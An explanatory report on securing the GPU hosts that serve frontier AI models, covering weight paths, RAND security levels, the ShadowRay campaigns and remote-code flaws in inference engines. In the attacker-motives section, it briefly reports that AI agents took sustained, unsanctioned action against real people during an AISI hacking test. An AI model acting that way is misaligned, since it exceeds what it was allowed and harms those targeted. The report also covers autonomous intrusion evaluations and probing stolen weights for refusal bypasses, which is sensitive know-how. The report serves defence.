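# Securing the GPU Hosts That Serve Frontier AI Models

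## What is inside a machine that serves a frontier model?

A frontier model is an AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable systems of its day. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model with suitable hardware and software. When someone types a question into a chatbot, or a company's software calls the model over the internet, servers in a datacentre compute the answer using weights loaded in their memory. These servers are called serving hosts. Securing a serving host means keeping out people who want the weights, the users' conversations or the computing power, while it still answers requests from strangers.

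Model weights can stay encrypted in storage, but a machine has to decrypt them to answer questions, at least on ordinary hardware, because its chips do arithmetic on the weights themselves. This makes the machine hard to secure, since it handles text from the public all day while holding an unencrypted copy of the company's most valuable file.

### The parts

A serving host is a fairly ordinary server except for its accelerators, which are chips for the arithmetic of neural networks. That arithmetic is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known accelerators, and Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job. The table describes one machine on sale, the DGX B300. Its figures come from NVIDIA's user guide, except those for the drives and the management port, which come from NVIDIA's product page.

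| Part | What it does | In a DGX B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Host processors | Run the operating system and all ordinary programs, and hand work to the accelerators | 2 Intel Xeon processors |
| Host memory | Working memory of the host processors | 2 TB, expandable to 4 TB |
| Accelerators | Do the model's arithmetic | 8 GPUs |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Fast memory in the same package as each accelerator; the weights sit here while the model runs | 288 GB per GPU |
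| Links between accelerators | Carry partial results from one accelerator to another | NVLink, through 2 switches |
| Cluster network cards | Connect the accelerators to those in other hosts | 8 cards, 800 gigabits per second each |
| Other network cards | Connect the host to storage and to administrators | 2 BlueField-3 cards, each with processors of its own |
| Drives | Hold the operating system and local data | 2 × 1.9 TB and 8 × 3.84 TB |
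| Baseboard management controller (BMC) | Lets administrators control the server remotely | Its own 1-gigabit network port |

Between the host processors and the accelerators runs PCIe, the standard connection for expansion cards in servers and desktop computers alike.

The BMC is a small separate computer on the motherboard that works regardless of what the main operating system is doing, even when there is no operating system. According to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the BMC can switch the server off and on, change its startup firmware settings, install new firmware and decide how the machine boots.

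The operating system runs on the host processors. A driver, together with a toolkit such as NVIDIA's CUDA or AMD's ROCm, lets programs use the accelerators. Operators usually want to isolate workloads from one another, which they can do with containers or virtual machines. A container packages a program with everything it needs but shares the operating system's core with other containers. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and a program called the hypervisor divides the physical machine among several virtual machines. Inside the container or virtual machine, an inference engine loads the weights, batches requests and runs the model. Two widely used engines are vLLM and SGLang.

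"Scheduler" has two meanings here. The cluster scheduler decides which machine runs which job. Guo and Tomlinson name Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, and Kubernetes, which manages containers. The inference engine has its own scheduler, which decides which users' requests the accelerators process together in the next few milliseconds.

### NIST's four zones

A host is best understood as part of a datacentre, and the most useful map of one at the moment is in the NIST draft. NIST published the draft in July 2026 and took comments until September 25. The map has four zones, and Guo and Tomlinson adapted it from an earlier NIST architecture for scientific supercomputers.

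The access zone faces outwards and authenticates users and administrators. In an AI datacentre, it also contains an AI gateway, the single control point for incoming requests to the model. The computing zone contains the serving hosts, the machines that train models, and the fast networks that connect them. The data storage zone holds the datasets and models. Administrators use the management zone to configure and repair everything else, and it also holds the monitoring systems, the logs and the security team's tools.

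The zones are defined by function, and a single server can belong to several. The DGX B300 is in the computing zone, and its eight cluster cards connect only to that zone. Its BlueField cards connect to the storage and management zones. Its BMC is soldered into the compute node but connects to the management zone over a separate network. A firewall between zones therefore protects a host only if it covers all of those ports.

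Guo and Tomlinson map only the computing environment, leaving buildings, power and cooling, personnel and most of the supply chain to a separate effort. In their draft, they also trace a request only as far as the server, so an account of what happens inside the server has to come from other sources.

### One request, there and back

A user's question arrives at the gateway in the access zone. The gateway checks who is asking, counts usage against a limit, may filter the content, and picks a server with capacity to spare. To filter a prompt it has to read it, so the prompt is in plain text at this point even if it crossed the internet encrypted. Guo and Tomlinson note that security and audit rules often require operators to log both the requests and the answers, which leaves another readable copy in the logs. (They also allow for a gateway inside the computing zone, for instance one that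 serves AI agents. The boundary isn't always where the diagram has it.)

Software on the serving host's CPUs splits the text into tokens, fragments of words that the model handles as units. Four tokens make about three English words. The engine's scheduler batches the request with other users' requests, and the tokens go over PCIe to the accelerators.

The model's work has two phases. In prefill, the accelerators process the whole prompt and store intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache, which saves the model from reprocessing the conversation each time it adds a token. In decode, the model produces the answer one token at a time. At each step, the host processor submits work to the accelerators, which compute one new token for each conversation in the batch and return it to the host.

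*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) shows how much traffic can pass between host and accelerator. The test ran a synthetic stand-in for a language model, with 36 layers, on one GPU with a batch of eight. Each decode step took about 181 submissions from the host processor and roughly 2.6 milliseconds. A 500-token answer would repeat that 500 times, although good engines record a whole step and replay it as one submission. The host processor communicates constantly with the accelerators, and a program that controls the host can see and alter what passes between them.

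Finally, the host turns the tokens back into text and sends it through the gateway, which may filter and log it.

Because of batching, the same HBM holds many users' conversations at once, all controlled by one program, the engine. No hardware boundary separates users' key-value caches within a single engine, so the engine has to keep them apart.

### The path of the weights

The weights travel much less often than requests do, typically when an engine starts, but they pass more places where someone could read them. The ordinary case goes like this:

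1. The weights lie in the storage zone as encrypted files. Only a program that obtains the key can read them. A careful operator leaves the keys with a key management system, a separate service that hands them out to authorised programs.
2. They cross the network to the serving host. If the operator encrypts that connection, an eavesdropper gets nothing useful.
3. The host decrypts them into host memory. **From here on they are readable.** The operating system can read them, and so can the hypervisor if there is one.
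4. They cross PCIe to the accelerators, readable.
5. They sit in HBM, readable, for as long as the engine keeps the model loaded.

The data drives are an easily missed sixth place where the weights may be stored. In a DGX B300 they total about 31 TB, so an operator who wants faster restarts can keep a local copy of the weights on every host. Drive encryption protects that copy if someone removes the drive, but it does little against an intruder on the running machine, which has already unlocked the drive.

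Asad and Grunseid also say that ordinary inference leaves prompts, key-value cache and weights in plain text in host memory and on the connections, where a sufficiently privileged party can read them. They count among those parties the hypervisor, the host's operating system, another tenant (a customer who shares the hardware) and anyone with physical access. A tenant would first have to break out of a container or virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the remedy, but their description looks uncontroversial. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, bases its recommendations on the same description. It recommends encrypted storage and transport at modest levels of security, but does not recommend confidential computing until its second-highest level. Confidential computing means running the model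 in a hardware-protected environment that the machine's own operator is not supposed to be able to read.

### Does a whole model fit in one machine?

Often, yes. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their frontier models, so the example has to be hypothetical. Take a model of one trillion parameters (a parameter is one of the learned numbers) and store each in one byte. The weights then take up

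1,000,000,000,000 × 1 byte = 1 TB, or 1,000 GB.

Now take a host with eight accelerators of 192 GB each:

8 × 192 GB = 1,536 GB, and 1,536 − 1,000 = 536 GB to spare.

So the host can hold a complete copy of the model and have about 536 GB left for key-value caches. AMD sells a board with this much memory, 1.5 TB of HBM across eight MI300X accelerators with 192 GB each. The model size is at least the right order of magnitude, since RAND assumed in 2024 that frontier weights run to terabytes, based partly on an outside estimate for GPT-4.

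The result depends heavily on storing each parameter in one byte. Guo and Tomlinson describe a shift from 32-bit and 64-bit numbers towards 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit ones, because smaller numbers need less memory and move faster. At 16 bits, the same model needs 2 TB and doesn't fit. At 4 bits, it needs 500 GB, and the host could hold two copies with room left over. Some GPU memory is also unavailable in practice. Asad and Grunseid put the usable memory of NVIDIA's B200 at 183 GB per GPU, so eight of them would have 464 GB free after loading the 8-bit model. A DGX B300 would have more than a terabyte free, using either the 2.3 TB of total GPU memory listed in NVIDIA's user guide or the 2.1 TB on its product page.

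The spare memory determines how many people the host can serve at once. Suppose the model has 80 layers and stores 2,048 bytes per layer for every token (these figures are invented but realistic). Each token then takes about 164 kilobytes, and a long conversation of 100,000 tokens takes 16.4 GB. The 536 GB of spare memory would hold 32 such conversations.

The weights have to stay in HBM while the model is serving, and the accelerator has to be able to read them there, because fetching them from somewhere safer when needed would be too slow. Split evenly, the terabyte of weights puts 125 GB on each accelerator. To produce one token for every conversation in the batch, an accelerator has to read its whole share, or less in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its sub-networks for each token. AMD's chip reads its own memory at up to 5.3 TB per second, so reading all 125 GB takes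 about 24 milliseconds. Over a network card of 800 gigabits per second, it would take 1.25 seconds, and users would wait that long for every token.

### When one host isn't enough

Larger deployments split a model across many accelerators, and often across many hosts. Engineers can do this in several ways. In tensor parallelism, each accelerator holds a slice of every layer, and the accelerators exchange partial results at each layer. In expert parallelism, which suits mixture-of-experts models, each accelerator holds some of the expert sub-networks. In pipeline parallelism, each accelerator holds a run of consecutive layers and passes its output to the accelerator that holds the next run.

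Hardware for this is available as whole racks. NVIDIA's DGX GB300 joins 72 GPUs and 36 host processors over NVLink, with 20 TB of GPU memory. NVIDIA's *Appendix B*, a parts list for such systems, puts four GPUs and two processors on each compute tray, so the rack has eighteen trays, each a separate host with its own boot drive and BMC. If an operator spread the hypothetical model evenly over the rack, each GPU would hold about 14 GB of weights and each tray about 56 GB. The operator could use fewer GPUs, and has a reason to, because communication between them takes time. When Asad and Grunseid served a 229-billion-parameter model with confidential computing switched on, four GPUs reached 94 percent of the throughput of eight.

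In a deployment of this kind, an intruder on one host finds only a fragment of the model, which can't run alone. This offers limited protection because the other fragments are in readable form on nearby hosts, connected by the accelerator network. That network commonly uses remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's processor. The relevant unit is therefore the serving group, the set of hosts that together hold one usable copy of the model. If the model fits in a single machine, the group is that machine. A popular model needs many groups, each with a complete copy of the weights in memory.

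### Attackers and Security Levels

How much protection such a group needs depends on who might attack it. Most of the discussion uses a scale that RAND drew up after interviewing 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defines five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), and a matching Security Level for each. The descriptions below follow the definitions as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces them.

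| Attacker class | People, time and budget for one operation | Matching Security Level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: likely stops amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: likely stops most opportunistic professionals |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with few resources but real access | SL3: likely stops syndicates or insiders |
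| OC4: standard operations of leading state services | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4: likely stops most of these operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of these |

RAND deliberately used weaker wording at the bottom of the table. SL5 is defined to give less certainty against its attacker than SL1 gives against an amateur. The budgets can also mislead because, as RAND points out, a state that has already paid for its tools and infrastructure spends far less on one more operation than an outsider would have to.

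Each Security Level is defined by the class of attacker it stops, and its checklist is RAND's estimate of the minimum protection needed. To derive the checklists, RAND's experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each class of attacker. RAND then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it guards against, and made adjustments after further rounds of consultation. The levels are cumulative, so SL3 includes everything in SL2.

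Strong security in one place doesn't make up for weak security in another. RAND gives the example of a system with otherwise comprehensive security and a second, less protected copy of the weights somewhere else. An attacker will take the second copy. A company that runs many serving groups therefore has the security level of its worst-protected copy, which could be a forgotten file on a local drive or the weights in a GPU's memory.

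## Why is such a machine worth attacking?

An intruder on a serving host can steal the model weights in its memory, use the computing power of its accelerators, or exploit its trusted access to other machines in the datacentre. A criminal gang may want eight expensive GPUs even if it has no interest in AI, while a foreign intelligence service can buy GPUs and would want the weights.

### The weights

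A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of producing them. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now years old. RAND says the thief needs only two more things to run the copy. One is hardware, and RAND estimated in 2024 that generating text cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its layers and how they connect. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. A thief might also be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Software is a smaller obstacle because vLLM and SGLang are open source, though adapting them to an unusual architecture would take skilled work.

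A subscriber can already query the model, so a thief gains the ability to use it in ways the company would otherwise prevent. The company can filter requests at its gateway, have staff watch for misuse and close accounts, but none of these controls apply to a stolen copy of the weights. The copy retains the refusals the company trained into the model, though a thief can weaken them by fine-tuning, a short further round of training on chosen examples.

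Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a frontier weight file "immediate, deployable capability" because a thief can run it, fine-tune it and profit from it without doing any research. They contrast it with stolen know-how, such as a better training method, which a thief can apply to many models but only with the computing power, data and engineers to train them. They add that the weights also reveal some of the know-how. A thief can also study the copy in private, for instance by searching for prompts that get round its refusals, with nobody logging the failed attempts. Those prompts have a good chance of working on the company's live service, unless its filters catch them.

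One fair objection is that a stolen model loses value as open-weight models, which anybody can download, catch up. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Someone who wants that capability and can wait half a year may not need to steal anything. The objection is weaker for models that a company hasn't released, or whose most dangerous abilities it offers only to selected customers, and AISI measured the gap only for hacking.

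The theft is also permanent. A company can't cancel stolen weights the way it can cancel a stolen password, because the thief can run them on their own hardware without any connection to the company. The thief takes a copy, so there is no missing file to reveal the theft. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, citing press reports from 2023 and 2024 about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

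### The computing power

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) puts the cloud price of an A100, an older NVIDIA GPU, at $3 to $4 an hour. At that price, a server with eight of them is worth $24 to $32 an hour, or roughly $210,000 to $280,000 a year if it is never idle. An intruder can sell that time or use it to mine cryptocurrency. Mining must normally earn less than the rental price, or people would rent GPUs to mine, but an intruder can still profit because they pay for neither the rental nor the electricity.

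An intruder's third option on a serving host is to use the model where it is. An intruder who controls the host can send prompts straight to the inference engine, bypassing the gateway that would otherwise check, count and filter them. The model's trained-in refusals remain, but the intruder gets unmetered use of it without moving a terabyte of data.

The best-documented thefts of AI computing power are the two ShadowRay campaigns, which the security company Oligo discovered and named. They exploited Ray, an open-source framework that spreads AI work across a cluster of machines. Ray accepts jobs without checking who submits them, so anyone who can reach its job interface over the network can run programs on the cluster. According to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, the flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and the first campaign took place between September 2023 and March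 2024.

Ray's maintainers dispute that this is a flaw. They designed Ray for closed, trusted networks and tell users to enforce security outside the cluster, so no upgrade fixes it. The remedy is to keep the interface off the internet, but many users left it exposed.

Lumelsky and Elbaz of Oligo say the first campaign compromised thousands of servers, and that attackers mined cryptocurrency, stole secrets and took data from running AI workloads. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, also lists the campaign, but its entry cites Oligo's report and so isn't independent confirmation.

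Oligo noticed the second campaign in early November 2025 and thinks it may have begun in September 2024. The attackers looked for clusters with NVIDIA GPUs and used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine in a cluster. They took about 60 percent of the processors, apparently so that the owners wouldn't notice. On one cluster, the miner occupied 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPUs as idle. The attackers also shut down rival gangs' miners. On November 5, GitLab removed the account they used to distribute their software, and within five days they had a replacement running on GitHub.

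The campaign's existence seems well established, but how large it was remains uncertain. Oligo's headline figure, reported by Lumelsky and Elbaz, is more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet (over 200,000 elsewhere on the same page), compared with a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. They confirmed only "a portion" of these as vulnerable or compromised, without saying how large a portion, and some were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. A caption on the page calls the growth tenfold, which doesn't fit a starting point of a few thousand. Oligo also sells protection against this kind of attack.

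Lumelsky and Elbaz describe the owners of the exposed servers as startups, research labs and users of cloud-hosted AI environments, so these were not frontier laboratories' serving fleets. The campaigns still show that criminals actively look for AI clusters and will take over any they can reach without a password.

### The trust of other machines

Machines in a datacentre use credentials to decide whether to accept each other's requests. These are passwords, keys or certificates that identify a program. A serving host has to hold several, because it fetches model weights and reports on its work without a person logging in. An intruder with full control of the host can use all of them. What the intruder can then reach depends on how narrowly the operator limited each credential's permissions.

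An intruder on the host can request weight files and their decryption key from storage just as the host does. If the host's credential covers only the model it serves, the intruder gains little beyond what is already in memory, but a credential for the whole store lets the intruder fetch every model the company keeps there, including unreleased ones.

If the host can submit jobs to the cluster scheduler, an intruder can run programs on other machines without breaking into each one. The ShadowRay attackers did this and also searched the machines for cloud credentials, which could have given them access to accounts outside the cluster.

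If a host can add entries to a logging system but not read or delete them, an intruder on that host can only send false entries. Permission to read would also let the intruder get other hosts' records, possibly including users' prompts, and permission to delete would let them erase evidence of the intrusion.

If the operator has split the model across hosts, an attacker who compromises one host could use direct memory access over the accelerator network to copy the rest of the weights from the others.

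The management equipment sits below all of this. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attacker with full access to a server may be able to alter its startup firmware, and that such a change survives wiping the operating system and replacing the drives. They also list known weaknesses in baseboard management controllers (BMCs) that let an attacker move from the BMC to the server it manages. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes the whole management layer as a "blast radius multiplier" because a compromise there can cascade across a cluster. The foundation studied datacentres that train models and left inference for later work, but the warning probably applies to serving hosts too, since they have the same kinds of BMC, firmware and orchestration software.

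### Conversations and answers

Two further gains are easy to miss because the intruder takes no weights and uses hardly any computing power.

An intruder can read what users type, including source code, contracts and medical questions, because all of it is in plain text on the host. A conversation of 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, or 450 kilobytes at six bytes a word, so copying one terabyte of weights takes as much traffic as copying more than two million conversations of that length. Any defence that relies on the size of the weights therefore does almost nothing to protect users. On shared hardware, an attacker may not need to break in, because Guo and Tomlinson note that a GPU can leave remnants of one customer's data for the next if the operator hasn't properly cleared its memory.

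An intruder can also change the model's answers. They could modify the engine to add hidden instructions to every prompt, or replace the weights with a fine-tuned version that behaves normally except on chosen subjects. Changing one host affects only the users whose requests reach it, while changing the weights in the weight store affects every host that loads them afterwards. Guo and Tomlinson also point to research in which Rowhammer, a technique of accessing memory so intensively that neighbouring bits flip, degraded the accuracy of models running on GPUs.

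Tampering of this kind could be hard to notice because language models already give varied and sometimes wrong answers. Guo and Tomlinson also describe how defective chips can produce incorrect results without raising any error. RAND's study excluded tampering, so its Security Levels measure only protection against theft of the weights.

### Compared with other machines

The table compares a serving host with four other machines an AI company owns. The entries describe a typical arrangement, which will vary between companies.

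| Machine | Weights held | Outside input | Number of copies | Network privileges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving host | A whole model or a share of one, readable in memory | Constant, from anyone with an account | One per serving group, so many for a popular model | Fetches weights, sends logs, has fast links to its group |
| Training host | Usually a share of a model, often unreleased, readable in memory | Little live input, but outside training data and researchers' code | Few per training run, spread over a large cluster | Reads datasets, writes checkpoints, has fast links to many peers |
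| Weight store | Complete files of many models, encrypted | None directly | Few | Supplies weights to many machines |
| Public web server | None | Constant, from anyone | None | Few, if the operator has separated it from the rest |
| Researcher's laptop | None, if the company enforces its rules | Email, websites, downloaded software | None, or one that nobody has recorded | Whatever its owner may reach |

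The weight store is a richer target than a serving host because it holds every model in one place. It also holds checkpoints, the snapshots that a training run saves so that it can recover from a failure, and the Foundation for American Innovation points out that each is also a portable copy of the model. But a company can put the store behind several layers of machines that the public never contacts. It can't isolate a serving host this way, because the host has to respond to requests from the public.

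Serving is awkward to protect for a second reason, the number of live copies. Suppose a company runs 1,000 serving groups, and an attacker has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of getting into any particular one. If the groups were independent, the chance of losing at least one copy in a year would be

1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5 percent.

In practice, the hosts run the same software, so they tend to be either all vulnerable or all safe. This lowers the figure, but it also means that one flaw can let an attacker into every host.

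A host also has to send answers out all day, so its operator can't simply block outgoing connections, and an intruder can try to hide stolen data among the answers. The ShadowRay miners similarly encrypted their traffic to resemble ordinary web browsing. Hiding terabytes of model weights is much harder than hiding a miner's messages, and RAND treats the size of frontier weights as an advantage for the defender.

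A company can restrict a serving host more tightly than a training host, where researchers change the code constantly. A serving host does one narrow job, and hardly anyone needs to log in to it or run new code on it. The engine has to read the weights, but RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require flexible read access to all of them.

### Who might attack?

RAND sorts 38 attack vectors, or methods that directly advance an attacker towards stealing weights, into nine categories. It included a method if it found evidence of real use, if most experts who commented thought the method was likely to emerge, or if several experts testified that it had been used secretly.

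| Category | Vectors | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the operator could have patched |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access-control system | 4 | Using a deliberate backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
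| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Sending a prompt that makes the software run code |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a small device |
| Supply chain | 3 | Tampering with code that the company uses |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Getting an agent hired |

Not all of these go through a serving host. In distillation, an attacker asks the model a very large number of questions through the ordinary service and trains an imitation on the answers. This is another alternative to stealing the weights, and it requires no break-in.

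RAND's feasibility scores, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), estimate the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. Success means getting closer to the weights, but stealing them may take several further methods. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an attacker of that class would probably steal a frontier model. However, an attacker who makes many attempts has a better chance of succeeding at least once than the score for a single attempt suggests.

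Eight of the 38 methods scored 1 for everyone up to crime syndicates and insiders, and higher only for state operations. That leaves up to 30 within reach of non-state attackers. Some need very little money. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce an estimate that the leading countries can each run more than 100 state operations of class OC4 a year, each with a budget of up to $10 million.

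RAND calls these scores a rough centre of expert opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the methods. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers, but disagreed about state attackers and especially about side channels, which leak secrets through physical effects such as power use or timing. On the AI-specific methods, they agreed mainly that nobody knew the answer. RAND suspects that the whole assessment errs on the low side, because most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years and many never become public.

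The experts also agreed that insiders are a serious risk. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents as insiders too, because in these programs a model takes actions on its own. Some evidence now supports including them. AISI disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine hacking tests.

### Skilled intrusion is getting cheaper

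RAND scored feasibility in 2024, when an attacker without skilled people had to hire them. AISI's tests suggest that this is changing. Its simulation "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full control, that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

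A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same network in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be luck. The newer Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulation built around industrial equipment that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The evidence for the longer trend is stronger. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete with 80 percent reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Both of these models later performed well above that trend.

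The simulated networks were easy targets in important ways. They were small and had no active defenders, the models started with access to the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Neither simulation reproduced a GPU cluster. The results bear most directly on lateral movement, which is what an intruder does after getting into the first machine. They suggest that, at this stage of an attack, operators can rely less each year on intruders being slow or unskilled.

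RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* gives better evidence of the price of an attack. In an earlier RAND study, people with access to AI tools struggled with hacking challenges, and the tools gave them no statistically significant help. RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Even the amateur on RAND's scale of attackers has a budget of up to $1,000. The prompts were simple and showed no real knowledge of hacking, and a person stepped in only when a process hung.

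Companies can refuse such requests and close accounts, at least for models that run on their own servers. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, attackers could download something comparable to Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, with no provider watching how they use it. Those dates are an extrapolation, and open models may take longer because Mythos Preview was so far above the trend.

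## Can an attack on the serving software reach the weights?

A hacker with a capable AI agent still needs a way into the datacentre. A serving host can provide one because it is built to accept text, images and sometimes video from anyone with an account. Some flaws in the software that handles this input let an attacker run a program of their choosing on the host, which is called remote code execution. Security researchers have found such flaws in several widely used open-source inference engines, and there is a working demonstration of weight theft for one of them.

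### What stands between a request and the weights

An attacker who starts with an ordinary request may meet seven boundaries:

1. The gateway checks who is sending the request and may filter it.
2. The request parser turns the message into data the model can use, which can mean decoding an image or a video.
3. The inference engine schedules the request and runs the model.
4. The container limits which files and programs the engine can see.
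5. The driver passes work to the GPUs and keeps one program's GPU memory apart from another's.
6. The kernel, the core of the operating system, decides what every program on the machine may do.
7. The hypervisor, if there is one, keeps virtual machines apart.

The first three handle the request. The other four mainly stop a compromised engine from reaching the rest of the machine. But the weights are inside those four boundaries along with the engine, so an attacker who controls the engine can read them without breaking out.

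A flaw in an inference engine matters more than one in an ordinary web program because the engine has already loaded the weights, and an attacker's code inside it has the same rights as the engine. That code can open the weight files if the engine can, or use the driver to copy the weights back out of HBM, which is a normal operation. An online shop, by contrast, usually keeps its customer records in a database on another machine, so someone who takes over its web server still has to request the records from the database, which can refuse or log unusual requests.

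An attacker who compromises the serving software may not get all the weights. If the operator has split the model across hosts, each engine process (a running program with its own memory) holds only a share of them. Many engines also parse requests in one process and control the GPUs from another, but this separation offers less protection than it could because both processes often run in the same container under the same user account.

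### Flaws in the engines

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server has this kind of internal division, with one program that receives requests and another that runs the model. The two exchange data through shared memory. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, from the cloud security company Wiz, describes three flaws that together could give an outsider control of the server. An error message disclosed the name of the shared memory, and another feature accepted that name without checking who owned the memory. Wiz lists model theft first among the possible results. It withheld the last steps of the attack, and NVIDIA released a fix 81 days after Wiz reported the problem.

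The Hacker News (2025) gives severity scores of 8.1 and 7.5 for two of the flaws Wiz found. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two others in the same server, each scored 9.8. An attacker could use them to crash the service, and the researcher who found them also considered remote code execution realistic. Each score covers a single flaw, so it can understate the danger of several used together.

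Large engines also divide their work among processes on different hosts, which send each other messages. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces one dangerous way of doing this through half a dozen projects. The engines packed messages in pickle, a Python format that can run code when the receiver unpacks it, and didn't check who had sent them. Oligo first found the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied the code from one project to another, and the vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM".

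Meta and Modular switched to safer message formats, NVIDIA added a cryptographic check on the sender, and vLLM made a redesigned engine its default. When Oligo published its findings in November 2025, SGLang's repairs were incomplete and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve was unpatched. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) lists two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3, so experts can disagree widely about how serious a single flaw is.

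To use these flaws, an attacker has to reach a port meant only for the engine's own messages. Oligo says it found thousands of ports open to the internet that use the messaging library ZeroMQ, but many other programs also use ZeroMQ, and Oligo says only that some of the ports clearly belonged to production inference servers. In a closed cluster, the flaws are more useful to an intruder already on one host, who could take over the other hosts in that serving group and collect their shares of the weights.

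The most serious vLLM flaw of 2026 involved video decoding. vLLM relied on outside libraries to decode video, and one of them had a memory error that a malicious file could trigger. Operating systems make such errors hard to exploit by putting a program's data at unpredictable addresses, but one of vLLM's error messages revealed an address. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), this reduced the number of guesses an attacker needed from four billion to about eight. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue.) The project's advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-4R2X-XPJR-7CVV* (2026), warns that vLLM has no authentication by default and that requiring an API key, a password for programs, doesn't stop the attack. GitLab adds that servers without a video model are unaffected.

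Action1's *CVE-2026-15969*, a software vendor's summary of several SGLang flaws, says a verified test showed that attackers can take the weights from a server with no API key set. A frontier laboratory is unlikely to leave such a server open to the internet. But engineers sometimes leave out passwords on internal networks because they trust the machines there, and an intruder already inside could exploit that.

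In November 2026, an attacker exploited an SGLang flaw to run code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers, according to The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026). From there, they reached an internal system and downloaded the account details of about 100 users. They also got into 18 AI agents on an older system, along with the agents' chat histories. On November 8, they could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in the company's confidential mode. That mode's hardware protection keeps out the machine's operator, but the attacker's code was running inside the protected environment, alongside SGLang.

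The Block doesn't mention weights or say which flaw the attacker used. About three weeks earlier, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026) described a critical SGLang flaw that lets remote attackers run Python code, but nothing published connects that flaw to the breach.

### Flaws around the engine

Some flaws are in the boundaries that are supposed to contain the engine. Wiz also found CVE-2025-23266 in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to GPUs. To exploit it, an attacker must be able to start a container from their own image (the packaged files a container runs from), as customers of a shared GPU cloud often can. The toolkit has extensive rights over the host while it sets up a container, and a malicious image could use those rights to take over the whole machine, including other customers' containers.

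An intruder who has taken over an engine can't necessarily use this flaw, because the engine doesn't normally have permission to start new containers. The flaw matters most when strangers share hosts, and much less when a company runs only its own images on its own machines.

Other programs on the host can have flaws too. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports one in DCGM Exporter, a tool that publishes GPU temperatures, memory use and errors for monitoring systems to collect. An attacker could crash it and leave the operator without that information. Researchers at the security firm Lava found the tool exposed to the internet without a password on more than 2,000 servers, which had over 12,000 GPUs in total. The flaw gives no access to weights, but the exposed data shows an attacker which hardware a server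 has and how busy it is.

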